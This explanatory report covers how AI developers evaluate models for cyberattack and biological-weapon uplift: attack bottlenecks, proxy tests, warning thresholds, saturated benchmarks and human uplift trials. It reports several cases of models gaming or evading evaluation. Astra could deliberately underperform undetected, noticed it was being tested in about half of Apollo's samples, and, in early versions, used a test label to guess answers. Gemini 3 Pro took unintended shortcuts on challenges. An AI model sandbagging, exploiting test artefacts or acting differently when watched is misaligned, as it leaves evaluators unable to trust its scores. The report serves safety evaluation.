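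Before any testing, this selection could have excluded a type of attack in which AI would have proved unexpectedly useful. The catalogue shows where attackers tried to use AI but not whether it helped them, and the last criterion relies on a judgment about AI's usefulness that the tests are supposed to inform.

To find the bottlenecks, the researchers took 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They divided each attack into the seven stages of a standard scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Ten of Google's offensive security specialists estimated what each stage would cost to repeat, assuming a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. They gave ranges for days of work and other spending, and a second specialist reviewed each case.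 The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Bottleneck in how many of the 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malware or other tools | 36% | 9 |
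| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to break in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Communicates with the compromised machines | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 18% | 5 |

By helping with one stage, a model can save an attacker no more than that stage's share of the total cost. If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. To reach the tenfold cut in Google DeepMind's cyber threshold at the time, AI would have to make the five most expensive stages free. Costs vary widely between attacks, though, and SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

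A stage can also take a lot of time or money without stopping attackers. All 13 attacks got far enough to do serious damage or threaten it, so the survey has no data on where attackers who gave up early failed. And a stage that takes a professional two days' work may be impossible for a novice. The survey is therefore much better evidence about capable attackers than about the unskilled ones that most safety frameworks emphasise.

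Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player must get into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The security firm Pattern Labs had never published the challenges, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. It could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, but only one of the 12 hard ones. It did best on tasks about evading detection (40%) and writing malware (30%), and worst on gathering information (11%) and exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also thought the field paid too much attention to exploiting vulnerabilities and too little to evading detection, where the model had done best.

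The process was meant to produce a score for how much a model cuts attackers' costs. But a model that solves 30% of malware challenges doesn't necessarily save an attacker 30% of the work, and it may save nothing if a person has to check every attempt. Experts still had to judge how much the results on the challenges would reduce attackers' costs.

### What later models changed

The hard challenges were a useful test for less than a year. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 11 out of 12, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google allowed 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked, so the score shows what the model can sometimes do rather than what it does reliably. The score also isn't directly comparable with Gemini 2.0 Flash's single success.

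Gemini 3 Pro had passed Google's early-warning line, a score set below the capability threshold to give the company time to act. Google had expected its models to outgrow the old challenges and had 13 new ones ready, each a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro could do nearly all the difficult individual tasks but solved none of the new challenges, and Google concluded that the model was still below the threshold.

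Within five months, two other models had completed the 32-step range, The Last Ones. By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Scores on easier tests had been rising for longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) denies that the latest models are a sudden jump. Early in 2025, forecasters predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models started 2026 at around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%, only slightly above the trend. This is reasonable evidence that general programming skill has improved steadily, but weaker evidence about attacks, because a steady gain in skill can suddenly make them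 possible.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends testing whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at planning an attack, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, developing complex malware, and gaining wider access inside a network. The list also includes carrying out a whole attack on a well-defended target without human help. The last item isn't really a bottleneck, but Gemini 3 Pro's results show why it should be included.

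### Why laboratory skill matters in biology

Broadly, someone who wants to use a biological weapon needs knowledge, materials, hands-on laboratory skill, a way to produce enough of the agent and a way to deliver it. A language model can help with knowledge but can't supply materials. People disagree about whether it can help with hands-on skill, which biosecurity specialists have long treated as the main obstacle for novices.

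The reason is that much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade, historically learned through something close to apprenticeship. Endy says that having the recipe doesn't mean you can bake the soufflé. Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced worker notices without thinking, and when something goes wrong, a beginner may not know which of many possible causes to look for.

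History gives this view some support. A review on the Eukaryote Writes Blog describes a book by Ouagrham-Gormley about the weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. All of them spent enormous sums and produced little of military value. The book attributes this partly to lost or poorly shared tacit knowledge, but also to bad incentives, secrecy and poor coordination. Money and scientists weren't enough for these programmes to succeed, but because they had several problems at once, we can't tell from their failures how much the missing skill mattered on its own.

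A model might weaken this obstacle by helping a beginner work out what went wrong. Companies test for this with questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, some of which include images. But these questions can measure only the part of the skill that people can put into words. Google calls the gap between model evaluations and real-world risk an open question, especially for tacit knowledge. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users, while people with less training got minimal help and were sometimes worse off. Laboratory trials, which come later, give more direct evidence.

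### Which attacker to model

That result is a problem for anyone who tests only with novices. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skill that a novice lacks, but may lack time or expertise in one rare specialism. A model can therefore remove one attacker's bottleneck without affecting the other's. In cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum finds that safety frameworks mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss the highly skilled, well-resourced groups that may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that these groups may be less of a concern because they may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms.

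Sandberg and Nelson built a simple model of this choice in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). An attacker must get through N independent steps. The chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve: it is low for weak attackers, rises steeply with power and then levels off. The number of attackers follows a power law, with very many weak ones and very few strong ones. The expected number of successes from any group is its size multiplied by pᴺ, where p is its chance of success at each step.

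Under these assumptions, an attack that does happen is likely to come from a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. If an attack takes fewer steps, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits every attacker the most, which is why it makes sense to look for bottlenecks.

Highly powered attackers aren't necessarily the most powerful ones. Once an attacker is nearly certain to succeed at each step, more power barely improves the chance of success, while the number of attackers keeps falling as power rises. The table shows this with invented figures, assuming each attacker makes one attempt.

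| Group | Number | Chance at each step | Successes, 1 step | 3 steps | 8 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 80 | 0.03 | Almost 0 |
| Trained individuals | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 125 | 4 | 0.001 |
| Skilled small teams | 100 | 80% | 80 | 51 | 17 | 1.2 |
| Well-funded organisations | 10 | 95% | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3.6 |
| Strongest state programme | 1 | 99% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

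When an attack has three or more steps, the most dangerous group in the table is one in the middle. The state programme would rank first only if the attack had more than 55 steps.

With the same figures, an evaluator who tested an AI model only with amateurs would miss a larger effect on skilled attackers. In the eight-step attack, a model that raised amateurs' chance of success at each step from 20% to 50% would add about 39 successful attacks. One that raised the skilled small teams' chance from 80% to 95% would add about 50, even though there are a hundred amateurs for every team and the teams' chance rises by half as many percentage points.

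Sandberg and Nelson's model puts skill and resources on a single scale and counts successes without accounting for how much damage each one does or how many people in each group want to attack anyone. The number of steps also depends partly on how the work is divided. So the model can show that a middle group could be the most dangerous, but not which group actually is. At least one terrorism scholar has reached a similar view by other means. Audrey Kurth Cronin argues in CTC Sentinel (2022), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, that the most significant new biological risks come largely from knowledgeable insiders, proxies backed by hostile states and irresponsible experimenters, most of whom are neither amateurs nor governments.

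AI may also make novices and experts harder to separate. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that chatbots used to help novices while specialised biology models helped experts, but that this division is breaking down as chatbots learn to operate the specialised models.

### How the analysis goes wrong

Attackers can sometimes avoid the bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of thinking up new biological threats, which experts agree is an obstacle. A model that fails at this may still help in ways that nobody tested. Attackers can also combine two models, using one for ideas and the other for details, even when each would fail the assessment alone. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 hard challenges it solved, although Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved them without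 the shortcut.

This error would show up in trials that let people choose their own methods, because whole attempts would succeed more often than the supposed bottleneck allows. If only 5% of participants can do a certain step but 20% complete the attack, at least three-quarters of those who succeeded must have found a way around that step.

Evaluators can also go wrong by treating the stages of an attack as independent when the same cause affects several of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed because it got the syntax of commands wrong, which can happen at any stage and is especially damaging in long tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that it did well at staying hidden partly because those tasks depend less on long runs of perfect syntax. If so, its scores partly reflected one general weakness, and a later model without it could get past several bottlenecks at once. A shared cause can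 also hold attackers back, as secrecy did by making coordination harder throughout the old biological weapons programmes. Testing each stage in an open, well-run laboratory would therefore have made the whole effort look easier than it was.

Evaluators can look for a mismatch between results for single stages and for whole attempts. Suppose 30% of people pass each of two stages. If the stages are independent, 9% will pass both, but if the same people pass each time, 30% will. The pass rates for each stage are the same in both cases, so evaluators have to record which stages each person passed.

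Removing one bottleneck can expose another. In Google's cost survey, exploitation averages just under 10% of the cost of an attack and delivery about 8%. If AI made weaponization free, exploitation would account for about 15% of the remaining cost and delivery for about 13%, so both would count as bottlenecks on average even though neither had become harder. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that experts overlooked a bottleneck in biological weapons for a similar reason. In Montague's view, one late stage is vastly harder than all the others, but the earlier stages seemed so difficult that few people thought about what came next. Montague concludes that only well-resourced groups acting deliberately could cause the worst outcomes. The argument is theoretical because empirical data are lacking.

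When the bottleneck shifts to a different step, scores on the old test approach the maximum while complete attacks remain as rare as before. Google saw this with Gemini 3 Pro. Evaluators who had only the old test might have raised a false alarm. Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake, treating the new bottleneck as permanent and relying on it for too long.

Finally, the experts may have an outdated attacker in mind. Google's cost estimates came from its own staff, who were considering attacks from 2010 to 2023 and an attacker without AI. Reviewers at the US National Academies found a related problem in a 2006 government assessment of bioterrorism, which relied on experts to supply fixed probabilities for what terrorists would do. They advised officials to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries. An alternative model that the National Academies published assumes that attackers watch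 the defences and react to them. If a company blocks help with one stage, attackers may switch to a method that uses a different one. Last year's list of bottlenecks would then describe an attack that fewer people attempt.

Incident reports would reveal an out-of-date analysis if they showed people succeeding with less skill than it had listed as necessary, or using methods it didn't include. The Frontier Model Forum recommends updating threat models from such reports for this reason. Experts can also predict threats too early. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes a 2003 prediction that home molecular laboratories were "not far off", and a later warning that commercial kits would make the tools of synthetic biology easier for biohackers to acquire. The paper treats the resulting fear of garage bioterrorists as a myth. This kind of error is harder to detect, because a lack of attacks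 could also mean that few people had tried or that the safeguards had worked.

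## Choosing tests that stand in for a dangerous ability

Once evaluators know which step holds attackers back, they choose a proxy test for that step and decide what a pass or a failure would mean. They usually learn more from a failure than from a pass.

### What a failure rules out

A rule-out test is one that a model with the dangerous ability would almost certainly pass, so failing it is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers to adapt, requires the task to seem necessary for the dangerous ability. The model must also still fail after the kind of serious effort that a malicious actor with full access might make to get it to succeed. That effort can include training the model on harmful tasks, giving it better tools and having several copies work together.

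Easy tasks make the best stand-ins for a dangerous ability. A model that can't spot a glaring mistake in a published laboratory procedure is unlikely to help a novice with subtler ones. But passing such a test doesn't show that a model would be useful to an attacker, because plenty of harmless models can pass it too.

Failing a test can be much stronger evidence than passing it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. They expect 98% of models with the ability to pass the test, and 40% of models without it. A fail would lower their estimate to below 1%, while a pass would raise it only to 38%. If models improved so much in general that 95% of those without the ability also passed, a pass would leave the estimate at about 20%.

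A failure is reassuring only if the evaluators tested the model properly. If clumsy prompting makes one in five dangerous models fail the original test, a model that fails still has an 8% chance of having the ability, about nine times the earlier figure.

This is why developers often state their conclusions as double negatives, such as "we cannot rule out." When OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it had lost its evidence that the model was safe. The company concluded that Astra had the capability only after further tests.

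### Comparing a model with an earlier one

Comparing the new model with one the developer has already assessed takes fewer resources. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer can show that the new model is weaker than one already judged safe, or that it is about as capable as a model made safe by particular safeguards, and then use the same safeguards again. The developer has to prompt both models in the same way, check that neither saw the answers in training, and separate questions a model couldn't answer from those it refused to answer.

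Small gains can add up to a dangerous one. If a company skips a full assessment whenever a new model scores no more than three points above the previous one, the score could rise 30 points over ten releases without a full assessment. Noise also makes small gains harder to detect. On a 100-question test, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a three-point gain may not show up.

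The Forum advises that modest gains are acceptable when a model is far from a threshold, but that small gains can matter when it is close. This is sensible, but a company that relies on comparisons may not know how close its models are. The Forum adds that many developers set in advance a size of improvement or a length of time that triggers a fuller assessment.

METR's template requires a new evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a model has four times the effective compute of the last model that had a full evaluation. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. Measuring from the last full evaluation means that small increases count toward the limit together. If each release uses one and a half times as much effective compute as the one before, the fourth release after a full evaluation passes the limit, although no release would reach it if compared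 only with its predecessor.

A comparison can also miss a new kind of ability. A model that gains a new way to help with laboratory work, such as interpreting images, may need a thorough assessment even if it scores below the best models on general tests. The Forum leaves this judgment to subject experts.

### Where the warning lines come from

A developer needs a numerical threshold to act on a test score. The cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), describe abilities or harms and contain no test scores. Developers and researchers therefore set early-warning scores separately.

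METR defines such a line as a score below which the developer is confident that a model hasn't reached the capability threshold. The template also asks for the developer's best estimate of what a model would score if it had reached the threshold. A model that scores between these two numbers may or may not have reached it.

METR left the thresholds blank in its "example draft", which is for developers whose models are well behind the frontier. The draft isn't one of the twelve company policies that METR counts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR tells developers to set their thresholds significantly below the scores of human experts and leading models, but lets them decide how far below. It gives some of those scores for reference. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biology protocols, the average expert scores 38% and OpenAI's o1 model scored 33%.

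The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has published numerical thresholds for cyberattack ability. The thresholds follow a scheme from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), in which a "yellow line" gives early warning of a "red line" that no model should cross. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets one yellow line at a safety score of 0.6 on CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. The safety score is one minus the share of challenges solved, so a model crosses the line when it solves more than 16. The other yellow line is at 0.5 on PACEbench, the laboratory's own test of more realistic attacks.

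The only justification the laboratory gives for setting the lines at 40% and 50% is its "empirical evaluation results". Both lines are somewhat above the best scores among the 18 models it tested, which were 25% on CyBench and 41.7% on PACEbench. Nothing in the report connects either line with a change in what attackers could do. The laboratory concludes that every model scored below both lines, but says it cannot rule out that frontier models have crossed them. It sets no score for the red line because it considers current tests too unrealistic and wants cybersecurity experts to make the final judgment.

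Whether a model crosses the 50% line on PACEbench also depends on how the test weights its tasks. Nine tasks with a single known flaw are worth 30% of the total, three networks with several machines 20%, one complete attack chain 20%, and two firewalls 30%. A model could cross the line without completing the attack chain if it solved all the single-flaw and network tasks and got past the badly configured firewall, while a model that completed the chain and all nine single-flaw tasks but nothing else would score exactly 50% and not cross it. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* introduced a new version of PACEbench with 17 harder scenarios, so a score of 50% on that version would mean something different.

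Google DeepMind calls its cutoffs alert thresholds. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro passed the one for cyberattacks, but it doesn't appear to have published the score that triggers the alert or why it chose that score.

OpenAI's thresholds for biology are easier to examine. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four tests of whether a model can help novices with laboratory work, each with an "indicative threshold" taken from human experts' performance.

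| Test | Line | Basis of the line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
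| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Outsiders can at least check the basis for these lines, but OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose the 80th percentile instead of, say, the average. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. The tacit-knowledge line isn't comparable with the others because it uses the group's most common answer, which is often better than most members' own answers. The capability threshold is about what novices can do with a model's help, so a line based on how well experts answer questions alone is only indirectly related to it.

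OpenAI had less information to guide it in choosing test cutoffs for its more demanding Critical threshold, which concerns novel biological threats. The company says that setting a cutoff "is difficult" for three new tests of biological prediction. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one test also on a simple statistical baseline. Astra did not reach any of these three cutoffs or the cutoff on a fourth, older test, but OpenAI expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more.

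### When a model beats the experts

The virology questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio created. Virologists wrote the questions, some of which include images, about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks out all the true ones and no false ones. Experts averaged 22% on the test.

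As long as models scored lower than experts, companies could use the test to help rule out danger. If specialists can barely solve these problems, a model that knows much less probably can't make up for a novice's lack of training. This argument no longer held in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. METR reports that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so companies can no longer rely on benchmarks alone to rule out danger.

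But o3's score didn't show that the model was dangerous. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, understand the advice and carry it out by hand, and the test covers none of this. When researchers later gave novices AI models in a real laboratory, they found no significant improvement in completing the core tasks from start to finish.

The strict marking also makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it is. Suppose every question had six statements and each judgment were independent. An expert who judged 78% of statements correctly would get 22% of questions right. To get 56% right, Astra would have to judge about 91% of statements correctly. Astra is still clearly better than the average expert, but not two and a half times as good at judging any one statement.

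The 31% line is therefore of little use for comparing the latest models, because they all pass it, and evaluators can no longer learn anything from a pass about the remaining obstacles. OpenAI thinks two of its other biology tests may be close to saturation and is considering retiring them. Replacements are expensive. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, $2.9 million, and models beat most such tests within months.

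### Full marks on ExploitBench

A saturated test can also hide how much better a new model is than the last. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, using 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning setting tested.

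OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had learned about the flaws or their solutions in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Up-to-date software would normally be protected against that second flaw, so this success is weaker evidence of an ability to carry out real attacks than the score implies.

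According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company therefore built another version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it, according to the launch announcement. Sol scored 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the limits on its attempts. Astra's score was more than three times Sol's on this version, compared with less than one and a third times on the old test.

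The drop from 100% to 39% reflects changes in the test as well as any contamination. The new version requires complete success, covers official Chrome releases as well as standalone V8, and may include flaws that nobody could fully exploit under the test's rules. Sol's score fell by a larger proportion than Astra's, which suggests that the new test is much harder. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, so even the new score may understate what the model could do.

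Models can also pick up clues from the test itself. OpenAI used to give models five candidate proteins and ask which would bind to a target. Exactly one was right each time, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. Some versions of Astra from earlier in training worked it out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". Guessing at random among all possible combinations would give the right answer about 3% of the time, but knowing that only one protein was right would raise that to 20%. OpenAI's warning threshold was 30%, so the label alone could have raised a guesser's score to two-thirds of the threshold. The final version of Astra scored zero, and OpenAI has retired the test.

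### When a low score is misleading

Contamination raises scores and can cause false alarms. Poor elicitation lowers scores, which is more dangerous when evaluators use a model's failures on a test to rule out an ability.

A model's score can depend on how evaluators count refusals. OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions about biology. Judging by the scores in the table, Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly and refused 16. Counting refusals as wrong gives 63%, well below the 80% line. Leaving them out, as SecureBio does in its own testing, gives 86%, and counting them as correct, as OpenAI prefers, gives 90%. OpenAI's method is reasonable for a safety test, since an attacker may find a way around refusals, but the result is an upper limit on what the model knows. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI also tests a version of the model trained not to refuse.

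Limits on time and effort have a similar effect. OpenAI first reported a score of 5.5% for Sol on the newer ExploitBench, because the test stopped each attempt after 300 turns. OpenAI acknowledges that real customers wouldn't face this limit, and looser limits doubled the score. Such limits matter even more in simulated networks, where attacks take many steps. The Shanghai laboratory ran each CyBench challenge only once and allowed up to three answers and 30 messages, so a determined attacker would probably have got more out of the same models. A model that scored 25% under these conditions may have been closer to the 40% line than it appeared.

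Changing a single setting can affect a model's test scores as much as switching to a new model. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved 5% of the CyBench challenges with step-by-step reasoning turned off and 17.5% with it turned on, while its scores on multiple-choice tests of cybersecurity knowledge barely changed. Users also keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a model after its release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid for only a limited time.

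More troubling, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception, the model mentioned being evaluated in 51% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Those tests were about honesty, but a model that detects a test could also hide a dangerous skill.

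OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when the company pushed it to. This doesn't show that Astra does so on its own, but it weakens the conclusions that depend on low scores, including OpenAI's judgment that Astra is below the Critical threshold for biology. The version trained not to refuse also scored below the lines, so refusals probably don't explain the low scores, but testing that version wouldn't necessarily reveal deliberate underperformance.

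### Tests that leave out the hard part

Even a well-run test can measure the wrong thing. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8b model answered 83% of the questions correctly on CyberMetric, a test of cybersecurity knowledge, but solved none of the CyBench challenges. DeepSeek-R1, the best model on CyBench, scored only 12 points higher on CyberMetric. Security knowledge evidently didn't separate the models that could break into a system from those that couldn't.

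Capture-the-flag challenges also leave out the search for a vulnerable machine. The attacker is told where to look, while a real network contains many machines that are not vulnerable. When the Shanghai laboratory placed a vulnerable machine among others that weren't, models often failed to exploit flaws they had exploited when the machine was by itself. None of the 18 models completed the full attack chain. ExploitBench gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixes it, so it doesn't test whether the model can find the flaw on its own.

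Some tests lack a real-world check on the answer. OpenAI has retired a test in which models designed DNA sequences and a second AI model predicted how well the sequences would work. A better score could mean that the designs had improved, or only that the model being tested had learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes. OpenAI's newer biology tests compare predictions with unpublished results from real experiments, which also makes it less likely that the models saw the answers in training.

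FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, avoids some of these problems by using real software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared route to success. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven in the hardest category, so the test can still measure progress by better models.

The results also show a problem with rule-out tests, which work only if a model with the dangerous ability would pass them easily. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. The differences may be due to chance, but if the categories had matched what was difficult for the model, its success rate should have fallen clearly from each category to the next. Evaluators who had tested Sol only on the easy challenges might have taken its 14% as a sign that it could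 do almost nothing harder. People's sense of what is easy may be a poor guide to which tests a model with the dangerous ability would pass.

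## Measuring how much a model helps people with written and computer tasks

A model's score on a test it takes alone doesn't show how well people would do with its help. People ask vague questions, distrust good answers and accept bad ones, though they also catch some of the model's mistakes. To measure what people can do with a model, evaluators run uplift studies, which compare participants who attempt a task with the model to participants who attempt it without. These studies are slow and expensive, and companies run few of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with running one.

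### How an uplift study works

Evaluators look for participants who resemble the attacker described in the threshold, such as people with no biology training if the threshold is about novices. They also decide what the control group, which works without the model, may use. Anthropic gives its control groups the internet because that is the easiest alternative for an attacker to get. This choice can determine the result. For example, if the control group starts with the key scientific paper, the model may show little added benefit.

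Evaluators then assign people to groups, ideally at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. Alternatively, each person can do some tasks with the model and others without it. This removes differences in ability between the groups, but people may carry over what they learn from one task to the next.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a third condition in which the model works alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the person may only be passing on its answers, and a cheaper test of the model alone would have given much the same information.

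Graders can mark each attempt as a success or a failure, or they can use a rubric, which gives points for each part of an answer. Rubrics provide more information about each participant, so a study can use fewer people. But a participant can earn most of the points for a plan that wouldn't work.

Evaluators can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it, because it allows comparisons between tasks scored on different scales. But the same ratio can describe very different changes, as can the term "significant" uplift in the companies' thresholds. In each row of this invented example, the model doubles people's chance of success.

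| Success without the model | Success with it | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | Highest possible ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 | 1,000 | About 39,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 50 | 20 | About 710 |
| 40% | 80% | 400 | 2.5 | 33 |

The last column shows how many people a pass-or-fail study would need for a 95% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

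If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model has given people a completely new ability, but the warning is unreliable in a small study. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would still contain no successes about 60% of the time, and a single success in the group using the model would then make the ratio infinite.

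### The studies of 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at the research organisation RAND, asked 36 people in teams of three to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two chatbots. The researchers found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, though scores were slightly lower with one chatbot and slightly higher with the other.

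OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of the students' answers by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI did not find these gains statistically significant.

For *CyberSecEval 3*, Meta had 62 of its employees, about half of them novices at hacking, attack a simulated network. Novices completed about 22% more stages with Meta's Llama 3 405B model than without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

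None of these results shows that the models gave no uplift. OpenAI's comparison of biologists had about 25 people in each group. If we assume that individual scores had a standard deviation of two points, a study of that size would detect a real gain of 0.88 points only about a third of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a company claiming its model is safe should instead run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data are precise enough to rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance.

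### Novices with several models and plenty of time

Researchers from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio gave novices much more time and a choice of models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study used eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with models or without them.

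People in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid AI-generated summaries. The others could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, and could compare the models' answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies differ more when the control group does well. If the control group had scored 50%, the same odds ratio would have meant an increase to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

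Novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. Their average score rose from 5% to 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and from 10% to 41% on a similar test about human pathogens. Novices with models also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that experts had taken. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on several of the same tests, so part of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time.

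The exception was a long virology design task, on which people scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind the task, and they suspect that not having to find it removed much of what a model could have contributed.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test the scores were 49% and 25%, and on LAB-Bench they were 61% and 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that test posted online, so the advantage may not be real.

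Participants seem to have lost points partly by trusting the models too little. About 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure how to interpret disagreements between models. Participants who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, so a more trusting novice might have got more uplift than the study measured, at least on questions the models could answer. But novices were poor judges of when to trust an answer. Even when novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

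The study is good evidence that models helped these novices answer hard questions, because the effect is large and appears on many kinds of task. It is weaker evidence about novices in general, because the written test results come from ten people, however many questions they answered, and most of them were staff paid by the hour.

The finding on safeguards is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues say that 89.6% of participants with access to AI models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. An AI model inferred this from participants' written comments, and some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The same labelling recorded AI refusals for 22% of participants in the control condition, who weren't supposed to be using AI.

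### Anthropic's twofold line

In one of several trials on biological weapons, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control score.

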